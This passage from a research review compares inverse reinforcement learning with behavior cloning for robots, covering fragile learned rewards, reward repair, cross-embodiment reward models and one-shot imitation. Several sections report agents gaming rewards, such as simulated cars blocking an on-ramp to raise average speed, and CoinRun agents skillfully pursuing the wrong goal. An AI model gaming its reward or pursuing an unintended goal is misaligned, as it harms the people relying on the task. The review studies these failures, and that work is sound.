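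Computing any of these distances also requires the true reward, or a good stand-in for it. They are useful for benchmarks, where the true reward is known, but harder to use in practice, since people learn rewards mostly because they can't write down the true one.

### Rewards that can't train a second policy

The AIRL rows in the table also show that the rewards failed even in the original maze. The policies that AIRL trained alongside these rewards did well there, scoring −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

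Gleave and colleagues suggest that each inferred reward was reasonable for the transitions its own policy made, but not for those an untrained policy makes. A new policy starts by moving at random, so it needs sensible rewards in states that the original policy had stopped visiting.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) studied these relearning failures in more detail. The researchers learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of short runs, not from demonstrations. A simulated judge usually preferred the run with more true reward. The learner alternated between fitting a reward to these judgments and training a policy on it, and the policy generated the next runs to compare. The researchers then froze the reward and trained new policies on it from scratch.

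On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained between comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. With more training, the original policy got better but the new policies got worse.

The proposed explanation is that a well-practiced policy produces mostly good runs. With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between runs with high true reward, while the 1-million-step data covered the whole range. A reward inferred from few bad or mediocre runs gives little guidance to a policy that is just starting to learn. This hypothesis fits the data, but the effect didn't appear in a small grid.

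A second experiment looked at false high scores. The agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a narrow gap, so the data rarely covered the other room. With a single neural network as the reward, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The networks sometimes scored states in the other room higher than anything in the data. When the researchers averaged five networks trained on different samples of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

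Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes where they have no data. If one of five networks gives the worthless room 1.2 and the other four correctly give it 0, the average is 0.24, and the agent chooses the best room. Averaging doesn't help if all five make the same mistake.

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can train only its own policy hasn't really learned a reward. At most, it has used the reward to learn a policy. If so, it has lost the claimed advantage of IRL over copying. They also note that some IRL methods do learn rewards that can train new policies. New policies trained on rewards from f-IRL, which did fairly well on the damaged ant, matched the expert.

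Retraining tests a reward more directly than a distance does, but the two can disagree. In the small grid, the EPIC distance began to rise after 400,000 steps of practice, while the new policies did as well as before. Retraining can also mislead, either because the training algorithm does badly with a good reward or because a bad reward's faults don't matter in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid that have the same best route if every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, one of them makes a detour away from a cliff worthwhile. Retraining on a dry floor would not reveal this difference, but the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

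### Rewards that depend on the wrong feature

A learned reward can also be right throughout training for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward from an expert's transitions. This should be easier than inferring the reward from behavior alone. They then checked which parts of the input image affected the prediction.

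In one grid, the agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block, which it then covers. The network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. This closely matched the true reward in the original environment, where the block disappears only when the agent covers it. When the researchers deleted the block from an image, the network output about 1, although the agent hadn't reached anything. When they added a second block, the network output about 0 for an agent that had just reached the first.

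The error did surprisingly little damage in a new grid with two goals. The network assigned a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. These rewards were wrong but in the right order, and a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that an object that erased the goal blocks would be disastrous because the agent would go straight to it.

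The reward network for the Atari game Seaquest had learned to use the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. Without the display, the network's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on the network's reward still earned 540 points per game, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display, the policy trained on the network's reward earned 712 points and the one trained on the true reward earned 1,746. Inspecting a reward can therefore reveal a suspicious feature, but not whether that feature will matter when the reward is optimized in a new environment.

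### Planning with several possible rewards

One response is to stop treating the learned reward as the truth. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea for rewards that a person writes by hand. A designer chooses a reward because it produces good behavior in the environments the designer has in mind. It is evidence about what the designer wants there, and weak evidence about anything else. They model this as

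P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behavior in the training environment)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent works backwards from this to a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that lead to the same behavior in the training environment come out equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote, unless the agent had a prior reason to favor one.

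An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. As a shortcut, the agent can find the best behavior for the written reward in the training environment, then run IRL as if it had seen about β demonstrations of that behavior. The same caution therefore applies to rewards inferred from demonstrations.

The test was a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and thinks only of dirt and grass when writing the reward. The new environment is 5% lava, and a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through it. The cautious robot samples many possible rewards, some of which penalize lava. It gives each step of a path the lowest score that step gets from any sample, then chooses the path with the highest total. It mostly avoided lava even when it had only raw sensor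 readings and no lava detector. It did less well when its inputs first passed through a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as a target.

Caution also helps in the building with two doors, where a false reward for waiting in C trapped the agent. If the left door is locked and the agent isn't sure whether that reward is real, it compares the worst case of each choice. Going to G is worth 0.81 whether or not the reward is real, but waiting in C may be worth 0, so the agent goes to G.

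But the demonstrations fit other rewards too. The demonstrator never entered B, perhaps because entering it gives a reward of −1. Going right would then earn 0.81 − 1 = −0.19, so an agent that plans for the worst case stays at S and earns 0, the same as the clone that pushes the locked door forever. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to using this uncertainty well.

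Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a version of this in which a person checks the agent's plan for each new task. If the plan is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person demonstrates the right behavior. The agent keeps a region of possible rewards, plans with the one at its center, and cuts away part of the region after each mistake. The number of mistakes is at most

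2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown reward values, however many tasks there are. With d = 4 and ε = 0.1, that is about 175 mistakes, so the guarantee is generous even for a small problem. It also assumes that the person can recognize a bad plan before the agent carries it out, or can tolerate the result.

### Repairing a reward

Another approach uses the optimizer to find the errors and then corrects them. In Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the starting point is again a handwritten reward. The method, PBRR, learns a correction g for each transition, so that the repaired reward is the written one plus g. It repeats three steps:

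1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask for comparisons between this policy's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one copied from a few demonstrations.
3. Fit g to the answers, but keep it near zero on runs that the written reward ranked correctly and on the preferred run of each pair it ranked wrongly.

Because of the last step, the correction tends to lower scores that are too high. If the first policy settled in the worthless room, the comparisons would show that its runs were bad, and g would lower that room's score without changing the other 99 scores much.

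Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in simulations of insulin dosing, highway traffic and pandemic restrictions, and in a small grid. In the traffic task, the written reward was average speed, and optimizing it led self-driving cars to block an on-ramp so that nobody could merge. PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four tests, usually with fewer comparisons. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, fitting a correction without the reference policy, and penalizing departures from the reference policy.

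The repaired rewards could also train new policies with different random seeds, so they passed the kind of test that McKinney and colleagues recommend. Training for longer than during the repair did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually worsened performance in the insulin task, apparently because the optimizer found errors in the reward that the shorter training had missed.

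The comparisons came from the true reward with simulated noise, not from people, and each result averages only three runs. PBRR also has to run the faulty policy to find out what is wrong with it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a diabetic patient. It corrects only the errors that the policy's behavior reveals in the environment where the repair takes place, so a room that is locked during the repair keeps its wrong score.

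### Policies that pursue the wrong goal

Defenders of IRL can reply that a policy may also competently pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels of obstacles and enemies. The agents were rewarded only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

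An agent can succeed without seeking the coin, because the coin often lies in its way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could plausibly come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another earned reward for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all, though it needed only half.

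These agents learned by reinforcement learning from the correct reward, not by copying. The experiment shows that a policy can remain skilled while no longer pursuing the intended goal, but it doesn't show how often this happens to cloned policies. If a policy were cloned from players who always ran right to the coin, its training data wouldn't show whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level either. IRL would have the same difficulty with these players, since both goals explain what they did. Langosco and colleagues also make this comparison.

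Learning to evaluate situations didn't prevent the mistake either. The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials, so the two networks had learned different wrong goals.

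Langosco and colleagues consider a capable agent with the wrong goal more dangerous than an incompetent one, because the capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. By that argument, a learner that re-optimizes a wrong reward is riskier than a clone, since it can find new ways to pursue that reward in each environment, while a clone is mostly limited to variations on what it has already seen.

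Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, scattering the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The 2023 follow-up instead let an agent keep learning in the new levels without telling it when it earned a reward. That agent turned back for the coin in one case where the standard agent stayed stuck.

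## Rewards learned from people and used by robots with other bodies

Inferring a reward should have its clearest advantage over copying when the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's. Most of what a person's fingers do while clearing a table has no equivalent on a two-jaw gripper, and ordinary video doesn't record forces or joint angles. But the table gets emptier whether a person or a robot clears it, so a reward based on how empty the table is could train the robot.

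In practice the reward has to be learned from images, and the demonstrator's body is in most of them. Different bodies also do the same task in different ways. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens in a cup. A person will probably scoop up all five at once, while a gripper may have to move them one by one. The person's video never shows two pens in the cup and three on the table, but the gripper has to pass through that state, so a useful reward has to score it sensibly.

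### Progress as a reward

XIRL (cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning) starts with videos of several bodies succeeding at the same task. Nobody labels the actions or marks which frames correspond. A network called an encoder turns each frame into a point in a 32-dimensional space, and the training method, temporal cycle-consistency, adjusts the encoder in four steps:

1. Pick a frame, number t, from one video.
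2. Find its counterpart in a video of another demonstration, by averaging that video's points with much more weight on the nearest ones.
3. Go back from this counterpart to the first video in the same way, and calculate the average frame number μ of the landing place.
4. Penalize the encoder by (μ − t)².

Suppose the first video has three frames, which the encoder places at 0, 2 and 4 on a line. If it places the three frames of another body's video at the same points, a cycle that starts from frame 1 returns to frame 1.02 on average, and the penalty is almost zero. If the encoder instead responds to the body rather than the task and places all of the second body's frames at 10, every cycle returns to frame 3, the nearest to 10. The penalty is then 4 for a cycle that starts from frame 1 and 1 for a cycle that starts from frame 2. To lower the penalty, the encoder has to place frames by something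 that changes in the same order in every video, usually progress on the task.

The reward is the negative distance to the goal in this space:

r(s) = −(1/κ) × ‖φ(s) − g‖²

Here φ(s) is the point for the current image, g is the average of the points for the last frames of all the videos, and κ sets the scale. The reward doesn't depend on the action, so an agent with different actions can train on it by reinforcement learning.

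Zakka and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional simulation where an agent has to push three blocks into a zone. The agents were sticks of three lengths and a round body with two gripping arms. The longest stick could sweep up all the blocks together and needed less than half as much time as the gripper. For each body, the researchers learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations by each of the other three, then trained that body on it. The new bodies learned much more efficiently with these rewards than with the other learned rewards in the comparison. In some cases they learned faster than with the true reward, which gives no credit for approaching a block.

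In another test, XIRL learned a reward from real videos of people pushing an object and used it to train a simulated robot arm. The arm needed less practice with this reward than with the task's own reward or with an earlier method that requires people to pair human and robot frames. Zakka and colleagues didn't train a real robot.

The new bodies in the block test were not very different from those in the videos. When the gripper was the new body, the videos still included the short stick, which also tends to move blocks one at a time. The medium stick's length is between those of the other two sticks. The results show that a reward can still work when the body's shape and actions change, but each new body had a demonstrator that worked in a fairly similar way.

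### Recognizing the same task

A reward can also measure how well the robot's behavior matches a video of the task. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a classifier called DVD to predict whether two videos show the same task. Training maximizes the average of

log R(d, d⁺) + log(1 − R(d, d⁻))

where R is the classifier's estimate that two videos match, d⁺ shows the same task as d, and d⁻ shows a different one. The videos come from a small set of robot recordings and a public collection of short clips of people, labeled with actions such as "closing something". A matching pair may show a person closing a cupboard and a robot closing a drawer, which pushes the classifier to respond to what happens to the objects.

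The robot chooses among many possible action sequences. A separate network predicts the video that each would produce, and DVD compares these predictions with a human video of the desired task. The robot then carries out the sequence whose predicted video matches best. The prediction network learns from data that the robot collects on its own in the test environment.

Chen and colleagues first changed the colors, camera angle and layout of a simulated tabletop. Training the classifier on both human and robot videos, rather than robot videos alone, raised success by about 20 percentage points on average. They then tested three tasks absent from the training videos, and finally used a real arm, with a file cabinet in the training scene and a toy kitchen in the test scene.

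| What DVD trained on | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new scene | Real robot, new scene and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot videos only | 32.7% | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Plus people doing 3 tasks (2 on the real robot) | 41.9% | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Plus people doing 6 tasks | 44.1% | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Plus people doing 9 tasks | 55.1% | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Plus people doing 12 tasks | 46.0% | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
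| No reward (random actions) | 20.4% | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The human videos clearly helped, but the best number of tasks is uncertain. With 20 trials, the standard error of the difference between two rows is about three successes.

Chen and colleagues also tested a cloned policy, which makes this one of the few studies to include both approaches. The policy was trained on the robot demonstrations, including their actions, and took a video of the desired task as input. On the new tasks it succeeded in 15.4% of trials, less often than random actions did. It had learned to ignore the video and repeat the movements for one of its training tasks.

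The setup of this comparison favored the reward learner. The cloned policy was trained on 120 demonstrations of each of three tasks, and Chen and colleagues note that similar policies often train on thousands. The reward learner also had a model of the test environment for planning. The test used the same robot as the demonstrations, so the study shows that reward learning can use videos of people, but not that it works better than copying when the robot is new.

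### Demonstrations that fail

XIRL assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested what happens when some don't. They used the same block-pushing world and added random actions to skilled policies to produce a mixture of good and bad runs. They learned rewards from 200 runs by each of three bodies, then used those rewards to train the medium stick.

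With XIRL's reward, the stick couldn't get a single block close to the zone. This is probably because cycle-consistency matches the end of a failed run with the end of a successful one, so the reward also rises toward the end of failed runs.

Feedback on the quality of the runs restored much of the performance. One method fitted a reward to 5,000 judgments about which of two runs was better. Another, XIRL-Buckets, sorted the 600 runs into 18 groups by quality and applied cycle-consistency only within each group. The table compares the trained policies' performance with Kendall's tau, a common measure of reward quality. Tau is the share of pairs of runs that a reward orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

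| Reward | Kendall's tau | Policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful runs only | 0.78 | Best, pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed runs | 0.61 | Failed |
| Judgments between pairs of runs | 0.80 | Good |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | Good, slightly worse than with judgments |

Neither method performed as well as XIRL trained on successes. The reward fitted to judgments barely rose after two blocks were in the zone, so the stick learned to push in as many as it could at once and leave the rest. The feedback was also computed from the true reward rather than given by people, who would probably find it hard to sort runs into 18 levels of quality.

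XIRL-Buckets ranked runs less accurately than the version of XIRL that failed, but it trained a much better policy. Mattson and colleagues suggest that errors in a few critical situations may matter more than overall accuracy, as in the example of the hundred rooms.

### Reward models for many robots

XIRL learns a separate reward for each task. In 2026, several teams published general-purpose reward models, which take a video and a written instruction and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Most start from a vision-language model, as VLAs do, but output a score instead of a movement.

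The training labels often come from when each frame occurs in a recording. *Large Reward Models* (2026) draws on 24 sources: 20 sets of robot recordings, two of people filmed from their own viewpoint, and two from simulators. It takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labels them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so nobody has to score them by hand. *RARM* (2026) also learns from the order of frames, but it uses general videos with no robot data. It scores a robot by comparing its camera image with one successful demonstration.

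Time is an imperfect measure of progress. If a person spends half of a video smoothing one corner of a towel, that corner counts as half the task. A model trained only on successes could also learn to give later frames higher scores, whatever the robot is doing. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a benchmark containing only smooth successes can't detect this shortcut, and calls for tests with failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries.

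Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, many of which show failures. Successful recordings get time-based labels. The model also learns to choose the better of two recordings, so it can learn from a failure that nobody has scored. The pairs come from three sources:

- a success and a failure at the same task;
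- recordings of two different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction is better and the other gets a progress of zero;
- a successful recording and a copy that runs partly backward, with falling progress labels.

They tested each addition on scenes from outside the training data. With time-based labels alone, the model's scores correlated with elapsed time at 0.93 in successful videos, but its Kendall's tau for ranking failed, mediocre and successful runs was only 0.31. Adding comparisons raised tau to 0.54, and adding recorded failures raised it to 0.64. The correlation stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so a benchmark containing only successful videos would not have shown the improvement.

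For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had few videos of real failures, so they made artificial ones. They kept the video of a success and changed the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Their smaller model's average error on a five-point scale was 0.85 with these examples and 1.45 without them.

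### Scores on unseen bodies

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot body, with scores that people have checked. Of the 22 models they compared, their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, just ahead of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 mini at 0.69. They kept tasks separate between training and testing but didn't do the same for bodies, so the benchmark doesn't measure transfer to an unseen body. Even so, their larger model's error was 1.39 on one set of recordings of a two-armed robot, about twice its average.

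Liang and colleagues tested new bodies more directly, using recordings from three universities that included six bodies, three of them absent from the training data. The correlation between Robometer's scores and time was 0.94 on these recordings and 0.92 on recordings from familiar sources. Its tau was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for Lee and colleagues' smaller model and 0.47 for the larger one. The results on the new recordings average familiar and unfamiliar bodies, and the rooms and cameras were also new, so they don't isolate the effect of the body.

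The benchmark *RoboValue* (October 2026) reports changes of body separately from changes of environment. On new bodies, models mostly kept their strengths and could still recognize success, but the three that were best at judging outcomes got worse at tracking progress when this required remembering earlier parts of the task. One model adapted with a single demonstration could also still tell success from failure but got worse at tracking progress. A reward that recognizes only the finished task can in principle still train a robot, but it gives no guidance until the robot first succeeds, which may take a long time with an unfamiliar body.

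Most comparisons between the models come from developers of a competing model. Liang and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues' model often gives full marks for moving the wrong object. *SARM2* (2026) reports in turn that, when robots folded shorts and cleaned a whiteboard, its own model followed pauses, struggles and failures that a version of Robometer missed even after additional training. *HELP* (2026) describes the available benchmarks as limited and fragmented.

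It is also unclear how well a benchmark score predicts a reward's usefulness. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy it trained. Mattson and colleagues found no such relationship. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues mostly compared versions of one model at different stages of training, while Mattson and colleagues compared rewards built in quite different ways.

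### Training real robots on learned rewards

Several teams have used these models to train physical robots. Lee and colleagues started with a policy cloned from demonstrations on a small robot arm, the WidowX, and improved it by reinforcement learning on two tasks in settings outside its training data. They compared their larger model's rewards with rewards given by a person and with those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model.

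| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloned policy only) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials. The learned reward produced most of the gain that a person's judgments did on the drawer task, and a smaller share on the toy task. Liang and colleagues got similar gains on a larger arm, starting from π0, an earlier VLA by the makers of π0.5. Training with Robometer's reward raised success from 20% to 85% on a simple task in at most 45 minutes, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With Lee and colleagues' smaller model as the reward, the success rates were 55% and 20%. *RARM* reports the best overall success among the rewards it compared, across nine simulated and four real tasks.

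These experiments show that learned rewards can improve a copied policy, but not that they can replace one, because the robots in both Lee and colleagues' tests and the π0 tests started with a policy cloned from the same type of robot. Both teams also used a training method, DSRL, that leaves the cloned policy unchanged and learns to choose the random noise that the policy turns into movements. The robot therefore practices only movements that the cloned policy could already produce. This probably makes practice safer and quicker, but the method can't be used on a body for which no policy exists.

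### Practice or demonstrations

A copied policy usually needs demonstrations on a new body, or a geometric model of the robot for methods such as Cloak and KITE. A learned reward needs neither on real hardware, but the robot has to practice. Practice takes time, failures have to be acceptable, and someone often has to reset the scene. Robometer can detect success and end each attempt automatically, but a person still had to put the objects back.

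The practice can be short if there is a policy to start from. Lee and colleagues ran 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt, which is at least 86 attempts. An operator could instead have recorded about 86 demonstrations on the same robot for training the cloned policy. Lee and colleagues compared their reward only with other rewards and with the original policy, so the experiment doesn't show which use of the time is better. Demonstrations may well work better when a person can easily control the robot. Practice is more useful when the robot is awkward to control, as with a many-fingered hand, or when it can do the task in a way its operator wouldn't think of.

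Liang and colleagues used Robometer on robots absent from its training data, working from recordings of each robot instead of letting it practice. A small arm called the SO-101 learned two tasks from a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations. Training on Robometer's rewards gave 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative reward, because the scores helped the learner tell good parts of the recordings from bad ones. For a two-armed robot, the team used the learned reward to pick out task-relevant segments of unlabeled recordings, then trained the policy π0.5 to copy them. Success was on average 4.5 times as high as with the best other selection method.

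Liang and colleagues also note that their model takes only images as input, so it can't detect how firmly a hand is holding an object until the object slips. This matters for new bodies because two hands may look equally successful halfway through a task when only one has a secure grip, and the reward won't steer the other toward a better grip until it drops the object.

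## Learning a new task from one demonstration

VLAs can take a new task as a written instruction, but a particular drawing or a preferred way to fold a shirt is hard to describe in words. Several teams therefore train policies to imitate a single demonstration of a task that was absent from the training data. These policies are still trained by behavior cloning, but their training examples pair a demonstration of a task with the correct actions from another run of the same task. Researchers call this one-shot imitation, or meta-imitation learning, because the network learns how to imitate.

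### The demonstration as an input

Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, trained a policy π(a | o, d), where o is the current observation and d is a whole demonstration. Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick a task and two demonstrations of it that start from different states.
2. Give the network the first demonstration and one state from the second.
3. Adjust the network to predict the action that the second demonstration shows in that state.

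"One-Shot Imitation Learning" tested learning from a single demonstration with a simulated arm that stacked up to ten blocks into towers. Each layout of towers counted as a task. The network trained on 140 layouts, with 1,000 runs of each, and received the positions of the blocks instead of images. On 43 new layouts, it succeeded 95% of the time when the layout took two stacking moves, 77% with four, 51% with six and 18% with eight. The scripted demonstrator's rates were 96%, 78%, 49% and 29%. The network's figures are for a version trained with DAgger, but plain behavioral cloning did about as well.

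Most failures came from clumsy movements, such as knocking a block off the table. In layouts that took up to seven moves, the arm built the wrong towers in less than 1% of runs. Within this family of tasks, the network almost always identified the layout shown in the demonstration.

### The demonstration as a training step

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, use the demonstration to change the policy's weights:

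θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L is the error in predicting the demonstrated actions, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α is the size of the step. Ordinary training takes many such steps. Finn and colleagues look for starting weights from which one is enough:

minimize over θ: Σ over tasks of L₂(θ − α∇L₁(θ))

L₁ is the error on one demonstration of a task and L₂ is the error on another demonstration of the same task.

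Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and pushes an object left if θ is negative and right if it is positive. Half of the training tasks require the action −1 and half require +1, the error is (θ − a)² for a demonstrated action a, and the step size α is 0.25. If θ starts at 3, one gradient step moves it to 2 after a demonstration of "right" and to 1 after a demonstration of "left", so the policy pushes right in both cases. If θ starts at 0, the step moves it to 0.5 or −0.5, and the policy follows the demonstration. Minimizing the average error after the step gives 0 as the starting value.

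In the main test, a real robot arm had to place an object in the right container and ignore two others. After meta-training on about 1,300 demonstrations, it succeeded 90% of the time with new objects, using one demonstration for each task. Two networks that took the demonstration, or just its last image, as an input succeeded 25% of the time. This comparison doesn't show which mechanism is better, because the input method may need far more data, and Duan and colleagues used 140,000 runs for it.

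A video of a person contains no robot actions, so there is nothing to compare the policy's predictions with. *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning* (Yu, Finn and colleagues, 2018) solves this by learning the error function. A small network turns the policy's internal activity over several video frames into a single number, and the update step lowers that number. Meta-training on paired human and robot demonstrations adjusts this network and the policy's starting weights together, so that the updated policy predicts the robot's actions correctly.

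With one human video of each new object, the robot succeeded in 94% of placing trials, 89% of pushing trials and 80% of pick-and-place trials. When the team filmed people in another room, pushing succeeded in 82% of trials if the video had a background from the training data, and in 67% and 73% with two new backgrounds. The robot chose the wrong object in one of 33 trials with the familiar background and in nine of 66 with the new backgrounds.

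### One red cup, three tasks

Suppose a robot watches a person put a red cup on the left shelf. The red cup was the nearer of two cups, the other being blue, and the left shelf was the emptier of two shelves. The person may have meant any of these:

- Put the red cup on the left shelf.
- Put the nearest cup on the left shelf.
- Put the red cup on the emptier shelf.

In the next scene the blue cup is nearer and the right shelf is emptier, so the three tasks require different actions. The demonstration fits all three equally well, and the policy's action depends on what stayed the same between the paired demonstrations in its training.

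| What paired training demonstrations shared | What the policy does in the new scene |
|---|---|
| Color of the cup and side of the shelf | Red cup, left shelf |
| Nearness of the cup and side of the shelf | Blue cup, left shelf |
| Color of the cup and emptiness of the shelf | Red cup, right shelf |

If 60% of the matching training tasks come from the first family, 30% from the second and 10% from the third, a network that fits the data perfectly gives the three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A second demonstration, in which the person passes over a nearer blue cup, rules out the second task and raises the probability of the first to 60/70, or about 86%.

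IRL has the same ambiguity, since three different rewards explain what the person did. An IRL designer resolves this ambiguity by choosing which features the reward may use and which rewards to consider likely. In one-shot imitation, whoever assembles the training tasks makes that choice, perhaps without noticing. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations in their input, also warns that in cluttered scenes the same actions can be consistent with different objectives.

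Finn and colleagues moved the target and the distractors between the two demonstrations of each placing task, so their policy learned to go to the target object regardless of its location. If they had kept the location fixed and swapped the objects, the same algorithm should have learned to go to the location.

The family of training tasks also has to be varied enough that the network needs the demonstration. If each training scene allows only one sensible task, the network can ignore the demonstration, as the cloned policy in the DVD experiment ignored its video. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of different training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task. After training on about 160 tasks in one simulated kitchen scene, a policy given a demonstration did 13% better on new combinations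 of object and destination than one given a written instruction.

The result reversed when a real robot trained on only three ways of folding laundry. The policy that received an instruction succeeded in 74 of 75 trials, and the policy that received a demonstration succeeded in 59. In 12 of its 16 failures, the demonstration policy carried out all or part of the wrong fold. The experiments differ in more than the number of tasks, but one would expect wrong folds from a network that never had to learn to tell demonstrations apart carefully.

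### Does the policy infer a goal?

One-shot imitation arguably infers a task's goal implicitly, while IRL does so explicitly. Two demonstrations of a task start from different states, so copying the first one's movements usually gives the wrong actions for the second. The network can predict the second only from what the two have in common, which is mostly the goal. Yu and colleagues write that their system has to recognize the person's goal implicitly. In their probabilistic reading, the starting weights act as a prior over policies, the video is the evidence, and the update step approximates the most probable policy. This resembles inferring a reward by Bayes' rule, but with policies as the hypotheses. The robot also avoids the practice that reward-learning methods usually need for each new task.

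Some experiments suggest that these policies depend heavily on the demonstrated steps. Patel and colleagues examined which parts of the demonstration their policy used at each moment and found that it followed the demonstration step by step. Removing the demonstrator's actions, or keeping less than one frame per second, made its drawings less accurate. This evidence is limited because in a drawing task the path of the pen is most of the goal.

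The block-stacking results are more informative because the final layout fully specifies the task. A policy given only that layout succeeded on 36% of new six-move tasks, compared with 51% for a policy given the whole demonstration. But in a simpler test, where a point had to reach one of ten landmarks, a policy given only the final state succeeded 100% of the time, and a similar network given the full demonstration succeeded 86% of the time. The intermediate steps seem to help when the policy hasn't already learned how to reach the goal, and otherwise to distract it.

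Even if a policy represents the goal internally, nobody can take that goal out and re-optimize it as they could a learned reward.

### Current systems

Vosylius and Johns (2024), in *Instant Policy*, generated almost all of their training data in simulation. They placed random objects in a scene, chose random points on or near them, and moved a virtual gripper through those points, sometimes attaching an object to it. They repeated each sequence with the objects in other positions to get several demonstrations of the same made-up task. The network trained on roughly 700,000 such runs, so the training tasks were very varied but not very realistic. Adding 20 demonstrations of each of 12 standard simulated tasks raised success on those tasks and on 12 others.

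*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) describes MT3, a system that stores demonstrations instead of training a policy. Given a request, MT3 picks the stored demonstration that best matches the wording and the object's shape and position. It then moves the gripper to the same pose relative to the object and replays the recorded motion without further feedback. One robot received a single demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours.

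The strongest recent result comes from *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a two-armed robot system on 193,462 robot runs covering 229 tasks, plus 5,847 human videos. Given one human video of a new task, the system estimates how far along the robot is, predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next if it keeps up with the video, and works out actions that would produce those images. This resembles the state-matching methods.

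| Method | Demonstrations per test task | Distance from the training tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues | 1 by the robot | Same kind of task, new objects | 90% |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 human video | Same three kinds of task, new objects | 80–94% |
| Vosylius and Johns, simulation | 2 | 12 tasks outside the training data | 82% |
| Vosylius and Johns, real robot | 2 | 16 everyday tasks, training mostly on made-up ones | 89% |
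| Dreczkowski and colleagues, taught tasks | 1 | None, since the system stores the demonstration | 78% |
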